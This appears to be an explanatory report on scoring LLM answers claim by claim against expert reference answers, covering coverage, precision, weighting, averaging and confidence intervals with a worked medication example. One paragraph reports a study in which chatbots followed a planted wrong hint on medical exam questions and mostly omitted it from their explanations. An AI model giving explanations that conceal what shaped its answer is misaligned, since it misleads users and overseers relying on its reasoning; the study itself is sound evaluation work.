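# Scoring LLM answers claim by claim against a reference answer, and how well the scores match expert judgement

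## What is compared, and what "faithfulness" means here

Claim-by-claim scoring grades a long answer from a large language model (LLM) against a reference answer to the same question, which an expert has written or approved. The evaluator splits the reference answer into short statements, checks which of them the model's answer supports, and reports the percentage supported. If a physician's answer contains ten statements and the model's answer supports seven, the model scores 70%. A second LLM now usually does both the splitting and the checking, because people would take too long to grade thousands of answers.

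The method matters most in fields such as medicine and law, where an answer can run to several paragraphs and only a specialist can tell a good one from a merely plausible one. It is useful there only if its scores agree with specialists' judgements. This is harder to check because papers call the same score recall, completeness, coverage or faithfulness, and many use "faithfulness" for a different quantity.

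### Why long answers need a finer comparison

A computer can grade multiple-choice and one-word answers by exact matching, but this doesn't work for paragraphs, because two physicians who agree on every fact will still write different ones. A single verdict of right or wrong also loses too much information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for short biographies, which averaged about 35 separate facts in eight sentences. Wikipedia supported 58% of those facts. Grading each sentence as right or wrong would still have lost information, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

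Older automatic scores compare wording. BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference text. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, measures mainly how much of the reference's wording appears in the output. BERTScore compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context, so "doctor" and "physician" count as close. Each returns one number for the whole text, which may barely change when the meaning is reversed. For example, "people with asthma should take propranolol" and "people with asthma should not take propranolol" differ by one word. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RAGCHECKER* that such scores work well on concise answers but miss finer distinctions in longer ones. In their data, BLEU, ROUGE-L (a common variant of ROUGE) and BERTScore correlated with people's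 overall preferences at 0.35, 0.43 and 0.34, while two human annotators correlated with each other at 0.70.

### Claims, support and contradiction

A claim is a short statement, taken from a longer text, that a reader can judge true or false by itself. For example, the sentence "Propranolol is a non-selective beta blocker that can narrow the airways, so people with asthma should not take it" contains three claims: propranolol is a non-selective beta blocker; propranolol can narrow the airways; people with asthma should not take propranolol. The third claim replaces "it" with "propranolol" because each claim must make sense without the others. Papers also use the terms "atomic fact", "statement" and "information point" for much the same thing.

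A text supports a claim if a careful reader of the text would conclude that the claim is true. Computer scientists call this relation entailment. For example, "propranolol can set off bronchospasm" supports the claim that propranolol can narrow the airways, though the two share few words. A text contradicts a claim if the two cannot both be true. "Propranolol is safe for people with asthma" contradicts the claim that people with asthma should not take it. Often a text does neither. An answer that doesn't say what type of drug propranolol is neither supports nor contradicts the claim that it is a non-selective beta blocker.

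*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking biomedical answers, separates these outcomes. It labels each claim in a model's answer "entail", "neutral" or "contradict" according to the medical literature that the system retrieved. The paper's illustration, which is also about propranolol and asthma, marks reference claims that the answer leaves out as missing. An earlier survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also distinguishes neutral from contradicted claims. It separates "intrinsic" errors, which contradict the source text, from "extrinsic" ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Extrinsic content can still be true. The survey cites work on summaries in which more than half of the names and other entities missing from the source were factual. A plain coverage score gives a reference claim zero whether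 the answer contradicts it or never mentions it.

### From the Pyramid method to RAGChecker

Scoring a text by its content instead of its words predates today's language models. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published the Pyramid method for grading summaries. Annotators read several human summaries of the same material and marked the content units, which are pieces of information that could recur in different words. Units that appeared in more of the summaries got more weight. A new summary earned credit for each unit it expressed, however it was phrased. The method thus measured how much of the reference content a summary covered, and people did all the work by hand.

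Min and colleagues took over the small unit, likening their "atomic facts" to the Pyramid's content units, and turned the comparison round. They split the model's output and left the reference side whole. A model's FActScore is the share of atomic facts in a response that a chosen knowledge source supports, averaged over the responses in which the model did not decline to answer. With Wikipedia as the source, biographies of 183 people gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The definition rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats:

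- whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate;
- every fact has the same weight;
- the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because the assumptions hold reasonably well there. The assumptions hold less well for medical advice, because guidelines disagree and a missed contraindication matters more than a missed drug class.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to report a share. Some earlier work counted a text as supported only if every piece of information in it was. Min and colleagues point out that under this rule, a biography with two thirds of its facts supported scores zero, as does one with only a tenth supported. The strict rule is still applied to individual sentences. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of summaries, the grading prompt defines a sentence as faithful only if the source supports every factual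 claim in it.

RAGAS appeared a few months after FActScore and evaluates retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and gives a language model the question along with the passages it found, called the context. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) calls an answer faithful if a reader can infer its claims from that context. A language model is prompted to break the answer into statements, then prompted again to judge, yes or no, whether the context supports each one. The faithfulness score is the fraction of statements judged to be supported. It needs no reference answer, because the tool is meant for teams that do not have one. In a test on 50 Wikipedia pages, the score matched human annotators' choice of the more faithful answer in 95% of pairs. The answers were fairly easy to tell apart, because ChatGPT had written one in each pair with access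 to the page and the other without it.

RAGChecker (Ru and colleagues, 2024) returned to using a reference answer. It extracts claims from the model's answer and from the reference answer, then checks each set against the other text. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of the reference claims that the model's answer supports. Others have kept only recall. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering inside companies, has a grading model list every distinct information point in the reference answer, then divide the number that the model's answer covers by the total. The result is called completeness, and the prompt says not to penalize correct extra information.

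### Four quantities

These scores differ in whose claims the evaluator counts and which text must support those claims. The table gives each quantity one fixed name and lists what others call it.

| Quantity | Whose claims count | Text they are checked against | Names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference coverage | The reference answer's | The model's answer | "Recall" (Ru and colleagues); "completeness" (*WinSyn*) |
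| Answer precision | The model's answer's | The reference answer | "Precision" (Ru and colleagues) |
| Context grounding | The model's answer's | The documents the model was given | "Faithfulness" (Es and colleagues; Ru and colleagues; Ji and colleagues) |
| Factual precision | The model's answer's | A source of world knowledge, such as Wikipedia | "Factual precision" (Min and colleagues); for open-ended writing, "faithfulness" or "factual correctness" (Li and colleagues) |

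From here on, this report covers reference coverage and answer precision. Both need a reference answer, while the other two quantities do not. Factual precision needs only a body of knowledge that users trust, which may be a structured database instead of an encyclopedia. For example, FAITH, the method in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), checks the claims in medical answers against a graph of medical concepts and the relations between them.

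Papers use even the plainer names differently. Ru and colleagues use "recall" for reference coverage but "claim recall" for the share of reference claims found in the retrieved passages. Claim recall measures the search engine, not the answer. Ji and colleagues use "claim recall" the same way. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses "comprehensiveness" and "factual recall" for how many relevant facts from a set of background texts an answer covers. This is close to reference coverage, except that no expert has first condensed the texts into an answer.

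The choice of measure can change which model looks best. Ru and colleagues ran four language models on the same passages, which a keyword search had retrieved for 4,162 questions in ten domains. GPT-4 had the lowest context grounding of the four, 87.9%, and the highest reference coverage, 49.7%. Llama 3 70B had the highest context grounding, 93.2%, and covered 44.9% of the reference claims. A buyer who took "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the expert's answer would have picked Llama 3 70B, even though GPT-4 covered more of the expert's claims.

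### "Faithfulness" in both directions

The RAGAS sense is probably the most common one among people who build retrieval systems. DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, also uses it, and *Integrating knowledge graphs and retrieval-augmented generation to identify clinical pharmacology gaps* applies the DeepEval score to summaries of drug-trial protocols. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, notes that an answer can be faithful in this sense and still be wrong, because the retrieved passage may itself be incorrect. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of workplace assistants, adds that a model can be faithful but leave an answerable question unanswered, because it correctly says that it lacks the evidence.

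A correct answer can also be scored as partly unsupported. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) applied RAGAS to twenty responses to questions that the supplied documents only partly covered. All twenty scored below 1, including five in which the author had found nothing unsupported. RAGAS counts anything the context does not state as unsupported, even sums calculated from figures in the context and the sentence "I don't have that information". The sample is tiny, but this behaviour follows from the metric's definition.

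Definitions of faithfulness differ on whether omissions count against an answer. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its evaluation counts contradictions and unsupported additions as unfaithful but deliberately excludes omissions, on the ground that an incomplete answer "invents nothing". Work on turning tables of data into prose does count omissions. One score in *SCOPE* (2025) estimates the probability that the text entails each fact in the table, and the probability that the table entails the text. The faithfulness score is the lowest of these probabilities, so one omitted fact is enough to make it low.

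Some medical papers also use "faithfulness" for agreement with claims or answers written by experts. For *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), physicians wrote the claims that a good summary of the evidence should contain for 800 exam questions. The paper lists overlap with those claims as one of two "faithfulness endpoints". The other is the share of a model's claims that have no citation or cite something that does not support them. The two measures can give different results. A general model with ordinary retrieval and Search-R1, a model trained to search, had almost the same overlap score (62.5 and 62.4), but 17.7% of the general model's claims were badly cited, compared with 25.2% of Search-R1's. *RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots* uses the term even more loosely. Its "medical faithfulness" is a grade from 1 to 5 that covers accuracy, completeness and agreement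 with physicians' answers. The study added this grade because its context-based faithfulness score did not measure agreement with physicians' answers.

The confusion over "faithfulness" reflects a real disagreement about whether the term should include coverage. If it means only that the model's claims have support, a model can do well by saying very little. Min and colleagues acknowledge this about FActScore. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) makes the same point about software documents: a very short specification can be perfectly faithful and omit most of what the program does. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) therefore includes coverage in the definition. It tests models on Formula 1 race data, from which a program can derive every relevant fact, and finds that the ranking of the models reverses once coverage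 counts. The paper argues that open questions have no such complete list of facts, so there is no fixed basis for measuring recall. An expert's reference answer provides a list, but only of what that expert thought worth including. Using separate names for coverage and precision makes this disagreement easier to see than using one word for both.

### Faithful explanations

Researchers who study how models reason also call an explanation faithful if it truthfully reflects the process that produced the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested this on 100 medical exam questions by adding a hint that named a wrong option. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini followed the hint in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of those cases, while the other two almost never did. Chen and colleagues also distinguish evidence grounding, which they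 measure, from "causal faithfulness", which is whether the evidence influenced the decision. Comparing an answer with a reference does not measure causal faithfulness. When the hint in the medical exam test named the correct option, all three models got 99% or 100% of the questions right, and comparing their answers with an expert's would not have shown how the models reached them.

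## The calculation from start to finish, on one medical answer

Coverage and precision need only counting and division, so one question is enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose a patient asks, "May I take ibuprofen while on warfarin?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen is a common painkiller. In this invented example, the physician's reference answer contains five claims:

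- R1: Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.
- R2: People on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it.
- R3: Paracetamol is the usual alternative.
- R4: People who take both drugs should watch for signs of bleeding.
- R5: People who cannot avoid the combination need extra clotting tests.

One model writes answer A, which makes six claims:

- A1: Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.
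- A2: People on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it.
- A3: Acetaminophen is the usual alternative.
- A4: Many countries sell ibuprofen without a prescription.
- A5: Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach.
- A6: Taking ibuprofen with food removes the bleeding risk.

A1, A2 and A3 match R1, R2 and R3, because acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol. A4 and A5 are true, but the physician did not mention them. A6 is false and dangerous. Answer B, from another model, makes only two claims, which match R1 and R2.

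### The five steps

1. List the reference claims. There are five.
2. List the answer's claims. A has six and B has two.
3. Match both ways. For each reference claim, decide whether the answer supports it, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the answer's claims, decide whether the reference answer supports it.
4. Count the matches and divide:
   - coverage = reference claims that the answer supports ÷ all reference claims
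   - precision = answer claims that the reference answer supports ÷ all the answer's claims
   - F1 = 2 × coverage × precision ÷ (coverage + precision)
   - contradiction rate = reference claims that the answer contradicts ÷ all reference claims
5. Repeat for every question in the test and average the results.

F1 is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Ru and colleagues use F1 as their single overall score.

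| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| Precision | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Contradiction rate | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 | 0 ÷ 5 = 0 |

A scores higher on coverage, and B scores slightly higher on F1. B omits the alternative painkiller, the warning signs and the tests, but its F1 benefits because it adds nothing that the physician left out. The dangerous claim A6 lowers A's precision exactly as much as the harmless claim A4.

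Precision is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues, 2025) applies Ru and colleagues' formulas to questions about company filings and describes precision as the correctness of the answer. Ru and colleagues call a claim "incorrect" if the reference answer does not support it. By that definition, three of answer A's six claims are incorrect, although five are true.

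The numerators of coverage and precision are both 3 for answer A, but they can differ because coverage counts reference claims and precision counts the answer's claims. If A had merged its first two claims into "avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises it, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding", an extractor might have listed that as one claim. It would still cover both R1 and R2, so coverage would stay at 3 ÷ 5, while precision would become 2 ÷ 5.

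### Two ways the matching can change the result

Suppose the matcher fails to recognise "acetaminophen" as paracetamol. R3 then counts as missing and A3 as unsupported, so one mistake lowers both fractions. A's coverage falls to 0.40, precision to 0.33 and F1 to 0.36. A now only ties with B on coverage and is far behind on F1. Matching that depends on exact wording can miss many true matches. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster tool for checking facts, compared the tool's claims and verdicts with those of a slower one. Their outputs matched on 23.7% of claims when the wording had to be identical, and on 71.6% when paraphrases counted.

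Answer A includes the bleeding risk (A1) but also the claim that food removes it (A6), so it both supports and contradicts R1. The table counts R1 twice, once as covered and once as contradicted. Many matchers can't count it twice, because they read the whole answer and give each reference claim a single label. If the matcher labels R1 "contradicted", A's coverage drops to 0.40. If it labels R1 "supported", the contradiction rate drops to zero and no score singles out the dangerous advice. The evaluator has to choose a rule for such cases before scoring, because the label determines whether A scores higher than B on coverage.

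### Giving some claims more weight

The basic formula gives all five reference claims equal weight, which rarely suits medical advice. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of real patients' questions, calculates coverage only over the claims that physicians marked as must-have. These were 892 of the 1,589 claims in 201 reference answers. If R1 and R2 are the only must-have claims about ibuprofen and warfarin, both answers have a coverage of 1.00.

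K-QA treats contradictions differently. Manes and colleagues count them over all the reference claims, including the nice-to-have ones, and report the number per 100 questions instead of a share of claims. The best score was 15.4, which is about 2% of all the reference claims, so reading it as a contradiction rate as defined above would overstate the problem nearly eightfold.

The paper also gives a general formula. Each reference claim has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the claims that meet a condition, such as being supported by the answer. For must-have coverage, must-have claims have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. Dividing the sum by the total weight gives a share.

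Less important claims can also count for something. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the scoring at TREC, an evaluation campaign run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each reference claim, or "nugget", is either "vital" or "okay", and the answer can support it fully (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). One of their six scores gives vital claims a weight of 1 and okay claims a weight of 0.5:

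weighted coverage = (points for vital claims + 0.5 × points for okay claims) ÷ (number of vital claims + 0.5 × number of okay claims)

With R1 and R2 as the vital claims, answer A gets 2.5 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71 and answer B gets 2 ÷ 3.5 = 0.57.

TREC's primary score is stricter because it counts only vital claims and gives no credit for partial support. The difference is large when an answer makes many points only partially. Pradeep and colleagues give an example about African rulers and the slave trade, in which GPT-4o labelled nine vital claims: four supported, three partially supported and two unsupported. The strict score is 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44, and with half credit it would be 5.5 ÷ 9 = 0.61. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), the follow-up paper, keeps the strict vital score as its main measure and stresses that it covers only recall. Claims can be weighted even without an expert's answer. *Beyond Precision*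 (2026) proposes an importance-aware recall that uses reference facts drawn from retrieved documents.

### The LiveRAG formula

The LiveRAG Challenge, a 2025 competition for question-answering systems, combined weighting, contradictions and relevance in one score. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report*, explain how it works. An LLM classifies each reference claim as Direct, Useful or Useless. It then gives each Direct or Useful claim a value of 1 if the model's answer supports it, 0 if the answer is neutral and −1 if the answer contradicts it. Coverage is a weighted average of the two groups:

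LiveRAG coverage = 0.7 × (average value of the Direct claims) + 0.3 × (average value of the Useful claims)

The weight of 0.7 balances Direct claims against Useful ones. The organisers scored grounding in the retrieved documents separately from coverage, so the weight does not balance those two. If a reference answer has no Useful claims, the Direct claims get the full weight.

We treat R1 and R2 as Direct and the other three as Useful. If the matcher labels R1 "supported", answer A scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.80. Answer B scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. The table compares this weighting with the others, also with R1 labelled "supported".

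| How the reference claims count | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Must-have claims only (Manes and colleagues) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vital 1, okay 0.5 (Pradeep and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Direct group 0.7, Useful group 0.3 (Carmel and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A covers everything that B covers, so no choice of weights can put B ahead in this table, but a penalty for contradictions can. If the matcher labels R1 "contradicted", the Direct claims average (−1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0, and A's LiveRAG coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.10.

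Because whole groups are weighted, a less important claim can count more than a more important one. If a reference answer has seven Direct claims and one Useful claim, each Direct claim gets a weight of 0.1 and the Useful claim gets 0.3. This can't happen at TREC, where an okay claim always has half the weight of a vital one.

LiveRAG uses "relatedness" where Ru and colleagues use precision. Relatedness is the number of Direct claims in the model's answer divided by the total number of Direct and Useless claims, so Useful claims don't affect it. It measures whether the answer keeps to the question, not whether it is right. In answer A, claims A1, A2 and A6 are Direct, and A4, on prescriptions, is Useless. Relatedness is therefore 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the false claim raises it because it counts as Direct. The organisers call the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness "correctness". It is 0.77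 for A and 0.82 for B, but A's score falls to 0.18 if the matcher labels R1 "contradicted".

Carmel and colleagues then rescaled correctness to run from −1 to 2. The harmonic mean is a doubtful choice when coverage can be negative. For example, the formula divides by zero when coverage is −0.5 and relatedness is 0.5.

### Combining coverage with grounding

LiveRAG's grounding score uses the same 1, 0 or −1 values, but each claim in the model's answer is judged against the retrieved passages, and the values are averaged over all the claims. Both scores counted towards the final evaluation, but the published leaderboards are in order of correctness. One team, which had heavily shortened the retrieved passages before giving them to the model, came sixth of twelve in its session with a grounding score of −0.91, close to the minimum. A single combined score would have hidden the difference between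 its middling correctness and very poor grounding.

Another way to combine two scores is to make one a condition for the other. Chen and colleagues do this when training MedAgent-R1, their medical question-answering model. A correct answer earns credit for accuracy only if every claim in its evidence summary has enough support in the sources it cites, because an average would let well-supported claims make up for a fabricated one. The share of badly cited claims was 4.7% in the full version and 12.8% in a version that rewarded grounding but did not make it a condition. Evaluators could apply the same idea to reference coverage, for example by giving no credit to an answer that contradicts a must-have claim. Answer A would then score zero, and B would keep its full must-have coverage.

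### Averaging per question or over all claims

A test with many questions needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose the model behind answer A also answers a question with 15 reference claims and covers three of them, for a coverage of 0.20. Averaging the two questions' scores (macro-averaging) gives (0.60 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.40. Pooling all the claims (micro-averaging) gives 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30, because the longer reference answer counts three times as much as the shorter one.

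TREC scores each question and averages the results. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) pools the claims from all questions for its main score and reports the per-question average as a check. The models ranked the same both ways, but the per-question scores were about 3 points higher because the models did better on questions with fewer claims. *TaxoBench* (2026) scored AI research agents on how many of the papers cited in expert surveys they retrieved. Averaging per survey also left the ranking unchanged, and it raised recall by 0.5 to 1.7 points. In its main table, *TaxoBench* pools recall across surveys but averages precision per survey, and it computes F1 from those two figures.

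For medical questions, averaging per question is usually better than pooling because it gives every patient equal weight. Pooling gives every fact equal weight, so questions with longer reference answers count for more, and that length depends partly on how wordy the physician was. In these two cases the choice changed the scores but not the rankings, so it matters most to readers who compare scores between papers.

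The order of operations matters for F1 too. If answers A and B are one model's answers to two different questions, the average of their F1 scores is 0.56. Averaging coverage (0.50) and precision (0.75) first and then calculating F1 gives 0.60. The second method never gives a lower figure than the first, and it gives a higher one whenever the ratio of coverage to precision varies from question to question. For example, Ru and colleagues report an average precision of 61.0%, an average recall of 49.7% and an F1 of 50.3% for GPT-4 with keyword search. Calculating F1 from those two averages gives 54.8%.

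### Refusals and empty lists

Suppose a third model replies only, "I can't advise on medicines." Its coverage is 0 ÷ 5 = 0, and its contradiction rate is also 0, the best possible. Its precision is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the evaluator must set it to 0, set it to 1 or leave the question out. Leaving refusals out rewards a model for answering only the easy questions. If refusals count as 0 instead, a cautious refusal scores no higher than a useless answer.

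Manes and colleagues point out that an empty answer gets a perfect score on contradictions. Refusals can also lower coverage. GPT-3.5 with both example answers and retrieved medical documents responded to 96% of the questions, and its coverage was 62.9% over all questions and 65.5% over those it answered. Adding only retrieval to plain GPT-3.5 seemed to reduce its coverage of must-have claims from 56.2% to 50.5%, but the version with retrieval declined 11% of the questions. If each refusal scored zero, it covered about 57% on the questions it answered, no worse than without retrieval. The pattern for GPT-4 is nearly the same.

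The simplest remedy is to publish the refusal rate next to the scores, as Manes and colleagues do. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of methods meant to reduce false statements, recommends reporting abstention rates and the number of claims per answer. The number of claims matters because answer B gets a precision of 1.00 with only two claims, and an answer with twenty correct claims would get the same score.

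Reference lists can also be empty. If a question has no must-have claims, must-have coverage is undefined, so the evaluator has to drop the question or use all the claims instead. When the model itself causes a list to be empty, it may be safer to penalise the model than to exclude the case. In training MedAgent-R1, Chen and colleagues gave an empty evidence summary the same fixed penalty as one with an unsupported claim, so the model could not gain by writing nothing.

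### How uncertain the average is

A different set of questions would have given a different average. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formulas for a percentage assume independent observations, but claims from one answer are not independent. For example, a model that confuses warfarin with another drug may miss R1, R2 and R5 together. Treating 1,000 claims from 125 questions as 1,000 independent observations therefore makes the interval too narrow.

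The size of the error depends on how similar the outcomes within a question are. If each question has *m* claims and the correlation between their outcomes is *r*, the true standard error of the pooled score is √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) times the naive one. K-QA has about eight claims per answer, so a correlation of 0.3 would give a factor of about 1.8.

The bootstrap avoids the problem if it resamples whole questions. For a test of 201 questions, a computer draws 201 questions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the claims from each one. It recalculates the average score and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. This also works for F1, which is not a simple proportion and has no ready-made formula for its standard error.

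In published comparisons, the correction ranges from modest to large. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampled its data in groups that shared the same background literature. This made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons did, but didn't change the ranking of the models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered standard errors. The software library *evalci* (2026) cites that paper for cases where clustered standard errors are more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, and cites work that found that standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

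Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated several kinds of interval and found the basic bootstrap among the least accurate when samples were small or scores were close to 100%. Adding a few imaginary successes and failures to the data before resampling made it more reliable. Anglin also studied texts grouped by author, much like claims grouped by question. When each author had written a moderate number of texts, resampling authors and then texts within each author was more accurate than resampling authors alone. When each had written only a few, it gave intervals that were too wide.

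To compare two models, the evaluator should subtract their scores question by question and resample the differences. On the warfarin question, the difference between A and B is +0.20 for coverage and −0.03 for F1. Some questions are hard for every model, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. The added precision matters because many expert-written tests are small. Dadopoulos and colleagues had 150 questions. If coverage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.30, the 95% interval for one model's average on a test of that size is about 0.05 either way.

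Resampling questions does not reveal mistakes by the extractor or the matcher. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* addresses part of this by collecting each model's answers three times and grading each set three times, which shows how much the scores vary between runs. But neither resampling nor repeated grading can reveal a consistent mistake, such as the matcher never recognising "acetaminophen" as paracetamol.

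## Turning the reference and the answer into lists of claims

The warfarin example started with a list of five reference claims. In practice, a physician writes the reference answer in paragraphs, and someone has to split it into claims. The number of claims is the denominator of every score, so two evaluators who split the same paragraph differently can report different coverage for the same model, even if they agree about every fact in it.

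An evaluator writes the reference list once and uses it for every model, so it is practical for experts to check it by hand. Each model's answer to each question needs its own list, so an LLM almost always writes the answer lists. An evaluator who reports only coverage doesn't need answer lists, because the matcher can check the reference claims against the full text of the model's answer.

### Who writes the reference claims

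Physicians can write the claims, as they did for MedAgent-R1, or a grading model can list them from the reference answer, as in *WinSyn*. Manes and colleagues combined the two approaches to build K-QA, having a model draft the list and experts correct it. They describe the process in unusual detail and report its cost.

The questions came from K Health, an online service where patients exchange messages with doctors. Medical professionals read about 26,000 candidate questions and kept 1,212 that a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history. Physicians then answered 201 of these in three steps.

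| Step | Who did it | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answers | Six physicians, plus one who reviewed | 400 | $26,000 |
| Split them into statements | Six other physicians, correcting GPT-4's drafts | 30 | $2,000 |
| Label each statement's importance | The same six as for splitting | 20 | $1,500 |

The physicians who wrote the answers had no time limit. They could consult UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, and PubMed, an index of medical papers, but could not use generative AI. They wrote for patients in everyday language, and their answers averaged 89 words.

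The process took a little over two hours and cost about $147 per question, nearly all of it for writing the answer. Splitting each answer into claims and labelling them cost about $17, so an organisation that already has expert answers can get an expert-checked claim list fairly cheaply.

When the physicians reviewed GPT-4's drafts, they amended, removed or added statements in 6.86% of cases. The error rate may be higher, because people who start from a draft tend to accept ways of splitting the text that they would not have chosen themselves.

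### Must-have claims and K-QA's two scores

Physicians' answers contain background as well as advice. One patient asked whether hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, affects metabolism or weight. The physician explained how the drug might lead to weight gain and added that doctors prescribe it for itching and anxiety. A plain coverage score would penalise a model for leaving out these uses, even though the patient was already asking about the drug.

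K-QA deals with this problem by labelling each statement "must have" or "nice to have". A statement is "must have" if a doctor giving advice would have to tell the patient, and "nice to have" if it is helpful but not clinically crucial. For a question about whether ringworm itches, the physicians labelled three statements as must-have and the fourth, which was about ringworm but not about itching, as nice-to-have. They settled the labels by discussion, so the final list doesn't show how often they would have agreed working alone.

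Manes and colleagues call coverage of the must-have statements "comprehensiveness" and the count of contradicted statements, whether must-have or nice-to-have, the "hallucination rate". A model therefore gains nothing by including nice-to-have statements but is penalised for contradicting them. In the paper's simplified example, the physician warned that combining Buspar (for anxiety) with Zoloft (an antidepressant) may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The model wrote that the two had no known major interactions. It scored 0 on comprehensiveness, because it supported none of the must-have statements, and 1 on contradictions. The name "hallucination rate" is too broad, since a model could invent an interaction that the physician never discussed without raising the count.

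The tested models are now several generations old, but their results show that the prompt can affect a coverage score. GPT-4 covered 57.5% of the must-have statements when given only the question, and 67.7%, the best result in the study, when given a longer prompt with three worked examples. The longer prompt also asked for relevant information that the patient had not requested and, where relevant, for coverage of children, pregnant women, allergies and chronic conditions. GPT-4's answers grew from 63 to 133 words. Its medical knowledge had not changed, so at least part of the gain must have come from the prompt showing it what these physicians liked to include. Length alone did not account for coverage, since Google's Bard wrote 242 words per answer and covered 62.5%.

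GPT-4 also did the grading. To check it, three physicians labelled 402 statements from 50 answers as supported, contradicted or neither. Pairs of physicians agreed 83.2% of the time on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 matched the physicians' majority label 83.0% of the time, and Manes and colleagues concluded that it could do the task about as well as people.

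The two percentages measure different things, though. A majority label is more reliable than one physician's label, so it is easier to match. If at least two of the three physicians agreed on every statement, an average physician matched the majority about 92% of the time. Part of that agreement is automatic, because each physician's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-4 was a usable grader in 2024, but these figures don't show that it was as good as a physician.

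### When the reference is wrong, outdated or one of several good answers

Coverage treats the reference as true. If one reference claim in ten is false, a model that makes only true statements can't score above 90%. It is also marked as contradicting the reference whenever it states the correct fact. Outdated claims have the same effect. If a guideline lowers a recommended dose after the physician wrote the reference, a model that gives the old dose gets credit, and one that gives the new dose is marked as contradicting the reference. Dating each reference answer and rechecking it when guidance changes would at least make such cases easy to find.

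A reference can also be right without being the only good answer. The prompt for K-QA's grader includes a worked example about whether people with diabetes can eat sweets. The physician's statement is to avoid them, while the model's answer is to limit them to once or twice a week. The example labels this a contradiction, which is literally correct. But many clinicians would accept either answer, and a patient might find the model's advice easier to follow.

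One remedy is to write the alternatives into the claim, if the expert knows them. Another is to collect several experts' answers and give more weight to points that recur, as the Pyramid method did for summaries. Evaluators can also count acceptable alternatives separately. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover the findings of published machine-learning papers. An agent may run a different but valid experiment and reach a conclusion that isn't in the paper. Its claims then count as false positives, but they are labelled "alternative" in the error analysis, where they are rare. Such alternatives may be more common in medicine, where patients can often choose between several reasonable treatments.

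### An audit that found most references defective

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) reports that only 44% of the reference answers in a physician's audit were fully correct. Software had generated these answers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often physicians' answers are wrong.

ClinicalBench has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients, such as whether a condition is current or which drugs changed between two admissions. Language-processing software produced the initial reference answers from the patients' notes, and physicians had made 54 corrections before the audit. The benchmark scores answers mainly by looking for keywords and doesn't split the reference answers into claims.

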